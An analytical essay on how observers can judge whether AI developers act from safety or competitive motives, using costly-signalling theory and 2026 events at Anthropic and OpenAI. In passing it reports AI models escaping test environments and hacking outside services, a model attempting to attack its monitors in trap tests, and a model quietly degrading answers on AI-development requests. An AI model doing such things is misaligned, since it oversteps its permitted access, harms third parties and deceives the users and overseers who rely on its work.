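In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo sorts research by approach because its effects are so hard to foresee. He asks whether the work concerns a model's average performance or its worst behaviour, and whether it aims to build something that works, to describe how models behave, or to understand the reasoning inside them. He classes engineering for average performance, such as training larger models, as capabilities research. He considers agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason, a central case of alignment research, and he places training on human feedback between these two extremes. In his view, most machine learning research fits neither label because it improves narrow applications.

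A funder can apply this scheme before there are any results. It also covers research into the internal workings of models, which Ren and colleagues left out for lack of established benchmarks. But Ngo admits that his placement of each field is subjective, and his categories don't match the measurements very well. He places adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attacks, in the worst-case column. In the 2024 study, one older test of it had a correlation of 81.5 percent with capability, and one of the jailbreak tests had −28.4 percent. Even agent foundations research may lead to capability gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on it, kept some research secret because it thought the results might help people build stronger AI.

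Defining alignment research by its goals would avoid these difficulties, but it would also make the frontier argument true by definition. If a team trained a frontier model to study its alignment, the whole training run would count as alignment research.

A better option is to score the work separately for each risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the risk from a hazard as the product of the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous substances, exposure by building its plants far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika connect alignment research with reducing the hazard, monitoring with reducing exposure, and robustness with reducing vulnerability. A developer using this approach would have to say which hazard its research addresses and how.

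An assessment of the research would also have to report the harms. A medical chatbot that knows more biology may give fewer patients bad advice but also be more useful to someone making a weapon. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models generally did better on truthfulness and also had more knowledge that could help an attacker. A single label of "safety" or "capability" hides this tradeoff. Separate scores for benefits and harms clarify what people disagree about, but they don't settle whether the tradeoff is worth making, because people disagree about how likely each danger is.

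### Training on human feedback

Human feedback is hard to classify because raters judge the whole answer. By preferring polite answers and correct proofs, they teach the model both politeness and mathematics, or at least how to write more convincing proofs. The high figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are to be expected if people like intelligent assistants. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers can improve on such benchmarks without making anything safer.

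That is a strong argument against using preference scores as safety results, but a weaker one against the training method. If a developer asks raters to reward refusals of dangerous requests, the same method produces something much closer to safety work. But Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company has a commercial reason to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and a safety reason to be careful about how it does so.

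An outsider can therefore learn very little from the name of the technique. They would learn more from the instructions given to the raters and from tests of the same model before and after training. The tests should include properties that people may not reward, such as calibration. In the 2024 study, calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models than in the base models they are made from, so tuning a model for conversation may make it more pleasant to use but less reliable about its own uncertainty.

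### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents that do safety research raise the problem in a newer form. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to mitigate ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, and each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

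Chen and colleagues scored each of the agents' methods by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, combined over three to five benchmarks. They used a geometric mean, so closing 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another would count as 40 percent, rather than the 50 percent an ordinary average would give. A method had to improve the model's results on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

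For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. The agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and that the human proposals closed 20 percent on average, but the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.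 Chen and colleagues present the result mainly as a case for having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

The methods look like safety research in their content. The agents started from a fixed model, reduced a particular fault and had to preserve the model's general ability. But the capability check excluded only methods that made the model weaker, so it would have admitted one that made it stronger. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the methods may have damaged unmeasured abilities.

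The agents themselves are much harder to classify. They read papers, propose a training method, run it and keep whatever raises the score, which is also how researchers improve a model at mathematics or coding. A developer could replace the safety benchmarks with capability benchmarks and use much the same system. The two kinds of score were hardly separate in an earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Agents looked for ways a weak model could train a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems cleverer than themselves, and measured success by how well the stronger model then did its tasks. Their best method recovered 94 percent of the possible improvement in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, but it brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

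Automation may even favour capability research. Anthropic observed in the same article that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capability research, and agents need a clear score to work towards. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment might improve more slowly than capability, because the worst failures might appear only during tasks that last for days, which would make each experiment slow.

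Automating safety research also has a commercial benefit. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. The test covered only the ten chosen failures. But if a company can do its alignment training with this little time and data, it can use the resources it saves for more safety research or release its next model sooner. If safety research is also harder to automate than capability research, a developer that divides its agents equally between the two will probably still speed up capability more. For safety to advance faster than capability, the developer would have to assign more of its agents to safety research, or hold them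 back from capability research for a time.

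## When does conduct count as evidence of motive?

A developer that kept its AI agents off capability research for a few months would lose ground to its rivals, so that decision would be better evidence of its motive than a good score on a safety benchmark. How much better it would be depends on how often a developer that cared only about competition would do the same.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. An observer multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get their new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

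Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a developer is safety-motivated rather than competitive. The probabilities below are made up.

| What the observer sees | Chance if safety-motivated | Chance if competitive | Likelihood ratio | New belief that it is safety-motivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a safety policy | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| It publishes no safety policy | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 25% |
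| It withholds a finished model in a close race | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| It releases the model | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

In the example, publishing a policy is very weak evidence of a safety motive, because nearly every developer does it. Failing to publish one is stronger evidence against a safety motive. Withholding the finished model is strong evidence of a safety motive, but releasing it is only weak evidence against one, since most safety-motivated developers would release it too.

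The result also depends on the starting point. A sceptic who began at 10 percent would reach only 40 percent after seeing the developer withhold its model. The result is also very sensitive to the 5 percent figure. A competitive developer might withhold a model because it lacks the chips to serve customers, or because the model is embarrassingly unreliable. If that happened 15 percent of the time, the ratio would fall from 6 to 2 and the belief from 86 to 67 percent. Arguments about whether a company's sacrifice was sincere should therefore focus mostly on what a pure competitor would have done in its place.

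Small signs of motive are rarely independent of one another, because a single decision to look responsible can produce a policy, a set of principles, an advisory board and many speeches. Ten pieces of evidence as weak as the safety policy would raise the belief from 50 to 75 percent if they were independent, but together they usually raise it less.

Since real developers have mixed motives, the calculation works better for a single decision than for a whole company.

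### When a signal separates the types

A costly signal is an act that reveals an actor's type because an actor of another type would lose too much by copying it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, traces the idea to Michael Spence's 1973 work in economics. It explains that signals are informative because some people find it harder than others to supply the knowledge and effort behind them.

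AI developers benefit from being believed to care about safety. An act distinguishes a safety-motivated developer from a competitive one if the competitive developer would lose more than this benefit by doing it and the safety-motivated developer would not.

Suppose being believed is worth $2 billion to either developer, through easier recruitment and friendlier regulators, and withholding a model costs either of them $3 billion in sales. The competitive developer would lose more than it gained by withholding, so it releases the model. The safety-motivated developer would lose the same sales, but it also values the extra time to make the model safe. If that time is worth $1.5 billion to it, its net cost is $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gain, so it withholds the model. The difference comes entirely from the value it places on safety. Neither developer would spend $3 billion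 on something useless to both, because each would lose more than the $2 billion it gained from being believed.

If a government then starts giving its contracts to developers with a reputation for safety, and B rises to $4 billion, both developers withhold their models. The likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the observer learns nothing about motive, although each company has given up $3 billion. Neither can easily stop, because the one that released its model would reveal itself as the competitor. Economists call this pooling. It may be good for the public, who get the delay whatever the reason for it.

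Safety-motivated and competitive developers can also act alike by both releasing their research. In a fierce enough race, withholding it might cost a developer $10 billion, and even a safety-motivated one would release it. The release would then be no evidence that the developer didn't care about safety.

A signal can also lose its value when it becomes easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications, where a tailored letter used to show that an applicant was able and interested. They simulated a labour market in which language models had made written applications useless as signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. A safety policy could likewise lose its value as evidence of motive once any company can adapt one from a competitor's.

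### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), written by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this theory to AI. It focuses mainly on how governments and companies can make their intentions credible. It describes four mechanisms, which differ in when the sender takes a loss and whether its later conduct affects that loss.

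| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing and evaluation |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
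| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can offset them | Investing in more interpretable models |

Tying hands works only if somebody will notice a broken promise and penalize the company for it. A promise to test models "appropriately" is nearly impossible to break, so a competitive developer can make it with little risk. Keeping a promise under pressure is better evidence than making it. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations described how Anthropic's relationship with the US government broke down in February 2026 in a dispute over military use of its models. This suggests that Anthropic will keep some of the limits it sets even when doing so harms its interests, though it is little evidence of why the company trains frontier models.

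The other mechanisms also have weaknesses. A company can't recover the money it spends on building a testing facility, but it needs to test its products anyway, so only spending beyond its commercial needs is informative. With installment costs, which are paid over time, the company may stop paying. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), the political science paper that introduced installment and reducible costs, gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad, where building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. Quek notes that a sender that could stop paying may also need to tie its hands. For an AI developer, this might mean signing a long contract with an outside inspector.

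Reducible costs are the hardest kind to use as evidence of motive. In Quek's theory, they make a signal more credible because the sender recovers them by doing what it said it would do. A state that builds bomb shelters would suffer less in a war, so its threat to fight is more believable. Interpretability research similarly makes it easier for a developer to keep a promise to examine its models. But the same research may also help the developer fix or improve its products. If a developer can recover the cost through better products, one motivated by competition also has reason to invest in the research.

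Quek tested how people respond to the four mechanisms in online experiments with 1,707 American adults. All participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Each participant learned of one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

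| Mechanism | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The wording differed between experiments, so comparisons within each row are more reliable. For every mechanism except reducible costs, low-cost signals were rated slightly less convincing than costless ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Quek takes this as support for an older conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. High costs clearly made signals more convincing for tied hands and sunk costs. For installment costs, the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could also be due to chance, and Quek suspects that people discount future costs.

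If this carries over to companies, small safety gestures will convince almost nobody. However, the experiments concerned threats of war, while a developer that claims to be careful is trying to reassure others, which states also have to do with one another. The experiments also measured what people believe, which can differ from what the evidence supports. In an earlier experiment, Quek randomly assigned some participants a high resolve. Those participants were more likely to pay for a signal, which made the signal real evidence of resolve, but the people receiving it backed down just as often without it.

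### The delayed release of Claude

CSET used two companies to show how private developers can go beyond public statements. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the steps taken to address them. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product.

In CSET's account, Anthropic chose not to turn its technology into a product, to avoid adding to AI hype. By waiting, it showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 seemed to have set off. CSET classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost because the company couldn't offset it later. It added that Anthropic wanted to promote industry norms and shared expectations about responsible development, and wasn't hoping to earn the money back through a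 larger market share.

CSET considered the system card a less successful signal, which seems right on the theory above. A system card takes work and can embarrass a company by listing its model's faults, but OpenAI published it together with the product, so it didn't lose sales by delaying the release. The comparison was awkward for OpenAI because Toner was on its board at the time, and Altman reportedly objected to it.

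The weak point in CSET's argument is its claim about what Anthropic wanted, which the delay was supposed to support. The cost of the delay does make a competitive explanation less likely, but how much less depends on what Anthropic expected to lose in 2022, when nobody knew how large the market for chatbots would become. If Anthropic didn't expect to lose much, the delay isn't evidence that it would have knowingly accepted a large loss.

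In February 2026, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but didn't release it for fear of starting an arms race, as NDTV reported. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it, while the world had probably "gained a few months". He was describing his own company's sacrifice more than three years later and had a strong incentive to present it well. But the basic sequence is not in doubt, and Claude was not released until March 2023.

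Some sceptics doubt that the delay did much good, because they suspect that OpenAI's staff had heard how capable Claude was and hurried to release ChatGPT in response. If so, the delay failed to prevent a race, but it could still have been sincere.

Many people took Anthropic's 2022 release delay, along with what they had heard from its staff, as a sign that the company would keep releasing second-best models. When it later released models that competed for the lead, critics accused it of breaking its word. Defenders replied that its statements were closer to a plan to stay at the frontier. Amodei called the situation in 2022 a "one-time overhang". If that description is right, the delay is fair evidence of Anthropic's priorities in 2022, but much weaker evidence of how it would act once it had investors and customers to satisfy.

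In April 2026 Anthropic again kept a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the model had advanced cybersecurity abilities, and Anthropic's own documents called it the company's most capable so far. This time Anthropic gave access to a chosen group of technology partners. That probably made the decision less costly than the one in 2022, because partners can become paying customers and everyone else hears how powerful the model is.

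### When safety pays

A safety measure is a costly signal only if it leaves the developer worse off, and many safety measures earn back what they cost. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, showed how much safety investment the profit motive alone can produce. In his model, everyone cares only about profit. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each such accident damages the agency's reputation or brings a fine. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over fees. Finally, the firms decide how much further training to pay for and how much to sell.

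Leaving out the provider's contribution, a firm that pays for k safety-training examples loses Ab/k^β to accidents and spends λk on the examples. Here b measures how expensive the accidents are, A how strongly the firm's profits respond to its costs, β how fast extra examples reduce accidents, and λ what an example costs. The total is lowest when

k = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

For instance, if β is 1, Ab is $1 million and λ is $1, the firm buys 1,000 examples, spending $1,000 on them and losing another $1,000 to accidents. With half or twice as many, the total would be $2,500 instead of $2,000. If accidents became four times as expensive, the firm would buy twice as many examples, and an observer might think it had grown more conscientious.

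The provider spends on safety too, even though accidents in the basic model do it no direct harm, because firms will pay more for access to a safer model. Tsoy found that the provider may still spend less than would be best for the whole industry, since its fees capture only part of the benefit to others. But competition between the firms generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

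The model covers toxic answers, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, which much of ordinary safety training also deals with. A developer's work on these problems therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Spending well above the most profitable level would be informative, but an outsider would need to calculate that level from quantities that companies don't publish.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it doesn't show how much work on reducing them profit would support. A company has some selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe, because one could destroy it. But it can't lose more than everything it has, while the harm to other people could be far greater. Its selfish reason is therefore likely to be too weak for the size of these risks, and spending to reduce them is better evidence of a safety motive than spending to make chatbots less rude. Tsoy's main analysis also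 has only one provider, so it doesn't settle what happens when AI developers compete.

A reputation for safety can itself be valuable. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She also complained that its first safety policy focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the everyday harms of existing chatbots. If she is right about the marketing, B is large for Anthropic, and the company would have to give up a great deal before its conduct ruled out a commercial explanation. Her complaint about the policy is harder to reconcile with a purely commercial motive, because everyday harms are the ones customers notice.

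Some safety measures also hurt competitors directly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card revealed that the model would quietly give worse answers to requests it recognised as cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers and developers objected within hours. A company might want such a restriction because it worried about AI development running out of control, or because it didn't want its product to help rivals catch up. The restriction is therefore almost no evidence of either motive, unless Anthropic gave up something to impose it.

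### What a competitor would not copy

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, looks at the same problem from the perspective of those who receive the signals. She uses "beneficence signalling" to mean all the ways developers can express that their technology and methods are good for society, including ethical principles, scores on fairness tests, agreeing to independent audits, and actions not intended as signals. She argues that statements of ethical commitment can't by themselves signal ethical intent, because they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and companies that behave badly can publish the same statements.

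One of Rosenstock's tests is fakeability, or how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. A set of principles is very weak evidence by this standard. A benchmark score is somewhat better, until developers learn to train for the benchmark. An audit can be much better, but only if the auditor chooses what to examine and can publish the results without the company's permission. Rosenstock also warns against treating every misleading signal as deception, because the company may not have intended to signal anything.

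A costly action is evidence of a company's motive only if the company expected the cost. CSET points out that signals can be inadvertently costly. In 2026 about five in every 1,000 words that Anthropic published concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's warnings. If Anthropic didn't foresee this, an observer can't infer from the ban why the company gave the warnings. Repeating them after the ban, knowing the likely consequences, would be more informative.

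To count as evidence of motive, conduct must also hurt the company's competitive position, not just its budget or popularity. Amodei said on the podcast that Anthropic's views on chip policy had made some of its own suppliers very angry. That is a real drawback, but a competitive company might happily accept it if the policy also keeps chips from its foreign rivals.

The best evidence of a company's motives comes from acts that help its rivals or slow the company itself. It might withhold a model from everyone while a competitor is about to release a similar one, or give away a safety technique that customers would have paid for. It might publish evidence that its own best model is unsafe before anyone else could have discovered it, or let an outside body decide whether a training run may continue. Giving an outside body that decision is especially hard to fake, because the company doesn't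 know in advance what it will have to give up. These acts are more convincing when they concern dangers that customers wouldn't notice, and when the company keeps accepting the losses after public attention has moved on.

Conduct that looks like a sacrifice for safety can also have a competitive reason. Some of the 2026 pauses in work on leading models followed incidents in which developers had lost control of their own agents, and a company that cared only about its business would also have had reason to stop.

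## What do developers do when safety and competition conflict?

Any developer will fix a chatbot that leaks customers' files, because the leak is both unsafe and bad for business. The fix is therefore no evidence of the developer's motive. A developer's choice can be strong evidence only when the safer option would put it at a disadvantage to its rivals, because only then would safety and competitive motives lead to different choices.

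It is seldom clear how much a developer has given up for safety, or whether safety was the reason. The loss may be smaller than the company claims, or something else, such as a lawsuit or a coming share sale, might have led to the same decision. A list of announced sacrifices also overstates how often companies choose safety, because developers have good reason to announce those choices and usually keep quiet when they choose speed.

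### Rules that depend on rivals

Some developers have written down in advance what they would do if a rival were less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules it uses to rate dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards. The revision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek summary of reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly admit the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards protective.

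A developer that cared only about risk could want a clause in its safety policy that lets it drop a safeguard once a careless rival has released an equally capable model without one. Suppose that releasing a model without the safeguard creates a 3 percent chance of a serious attack within a year. After the rival's release, most attackers already have what they need, and a second such model might raise the chance only to 3.2 percent. The safeguard would then prevent 0.2 percentage points of risk instead of 3, and the developer would probably lose more customers by keeping it than before. A competitive developer would want the clause too, because otherwise following its own rules could mean losing the market to a company that has none.

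The calculation is flawed because each developer counts only the risk it adds to what others have already created. If five developers follow the careless one, each adding 0.2 points, together they add a full point of risk that none of them thought worth preventing. The least careful company then sets the standard for the rest. This should bother a sincere developer more than a competitive one, so a sincere developer would want to combine the clause with some effort to keep standards from falling.

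Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) once said when the company might lower its safeguards because of a rival. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how this escape clause grew. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The next version covered any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. That promise is some evidence of sincerity, although a company that had fallen behind might lobby for the same regulation.

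The wording of a clause that lets a developer relax its safety standards in response to a rival is poor evidence of the developer's motive, but how the developer uses the clause would be better evidence. An observer would want to know whether the developer published its evidence before relaxing a standard, and whether it restored the standard when the rival's safety improved.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

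In the most disputed case of 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge that had never required it to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would have to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability and the matching safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain this pledge.

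The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, applying the frontier argument to its own commitments. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the others set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research.

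Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared before the trial finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop.

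Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but need not delay.

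So the promise doesn't cover a close race with a careless rival, where a safety-motivated developer and a competitive one would be most likely to act differently. If Anthropic continues development in that situation, it will be following its policy, and observers will learn little about its motives. They would learn more from a delay while Anthropic was far ahead, because a competitive developer would use its lead to sell more or to get further ahead. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and in such a crowded field it will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is close behind.

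Rewriting the policy lost Anthropic some credibility but no sales. Anthropic made the change early, conceding that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A competitive company would drop such a promise shortly before keeping it became expensive, which is probably also when a company that believed the frontier argument would drop it, because pausing alone would look likely to make things worse.

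Williams and Freund at first disliked the change. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act, whereas a report conceding that the risk is too high but defending the release anyway would not. They also faulted Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the pledge was unconditional. After reading the new policy more closely, they saw it more favorably, mainly because it requires Anthropic to publish its safety goals and regular risk reports. Losing the pledge also troubled them less than it troubled other critics, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have either fallen behind or used the escape clause, and using the clause would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic admit what it would not do.

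Whether Anthropic behaved as its explanation implies is a better test than the broken pledge. If only competition keeps it from pausing, it should readily accept safeguards that barely weaken its competitive position, and it should push hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought it fell short on both. It could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve releases above a certain capability. They also thought it did less to get stronger regulation than its explanation implies it should, although they allowed for the political climate.

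However, Anthropic kept its existing protections and took on a duty that a purely competitive company would rather avoid. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining why it went ahead with its models, including some that it uses only internally. These reports could expose decisions to favour speed that would otherwise stay hidden. But Anthropic writes them itself, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow conditions. Overall, the rewrite slightly supports the competitive reading, mostly because Anthropic left out commitments that would have been easy to make. The company has since revised its policy several times, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still has the appendix on competitors.

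### OpenAI stops some of its training

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. On 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

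Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for the monitored activity.

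The sacrifice was real but limited. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers had continued. A pause in training does not reduce sales of a company's existing models. OpenAI lost some of the lead its next models might have had in reaching the market before its rivals', but outsiders can't tell how much, because they don't know how long the security repairs would have delayed the work anyway.

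A developer motivated by competition would also have stopped something. Models that attack other companies can lead to lawsuits and frighten customers, and they may damage their own developer's systems. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and a second attack would have been hard to explain to investors. Regulators were also interested. In September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

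If OpenAI had a safety motive beyond these reasons, it should have stopped more work than the security failure required, and it should have waited for evidence about the models as well as for fixes to the environments they ran in. There are signs of both. OpenAI held back its largest run partly to gather evidence of alignment, and it said it was moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. A company motivated only by competition would have moved its next product first. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it followed the order it described.

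OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as critical in cybersecurity but judged its safeguards good enough for release, 25 days after it had first raised the possibility. It had new evidence from tests that gave models very hard cyber tasks and set traps to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that Astra had passed, while a delay was costing it money. Either a safety-motivated company acting in good faith or a competitive one looking for a respectable moment to resume could have made the same decision.

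### Anthropic's smaller halt

Anthropic reacted differently at first. It published a 186-page report and said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if people followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the divergence "a bit of a script flip", because OpenAI was now the company slowing down. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to slow down if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

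The obvious explanation for why OpenAI paused and the other company didn't is that OpenAI had more to repair. It had just suffered the worse security failure, and it could not rule out that one of its models warranted its most serious cyber rating. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so the sale alone can't explain the difference. The pause doesn't show that OpenAI cared more about safety.

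On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Such evaluations are mostly safety work, so stopping them does little harm to a company's competitive position. The training environments are closer to capability research, and pausing them might have slowed the next model. But any developer would take both measures after finding that its tests had reached real victims, so they hardly help to distinguish safety motives from competitive ones.

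### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposes slowing capability gains, as an earlier section described. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, because a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his three-step plan, companies would admit independent evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

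Anthropic's only immediate commitment in the essay was to the evaluators. Slowing down was to come through agreement with others, and Amodei expected some forms of it to need government help because of legal obstacles. He added that pacing did not mean halting training. The essay alone therefore required Anthropic to give up little.

His rivals Altman, Hassabis and Musk quickly supported him, with Musk writing "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan, and that Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development. Such agreement is easy as long as nobody expects to be held to it. President Trump soon rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI.

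A more serious objection is that a slowdown favours whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the commentator Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" while preparing to sell shares. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

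Whether the leading developer gains from a slowdown depends on the slowdown's form. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead of its nearest rival on a capability index and every developer improves by 12 points a year, which puts the rival six months behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the gap is still 6 points, but the rival now needs a year to reach the leader's current level, so the leader can charge for the better model for twice as long. If the rule instead sets a ceiling that no model may pass until evaluators confirm its safeguards, the leader reaches the ceiling first and has to wait. If it is still waiting six months later, the rival catches up completely.

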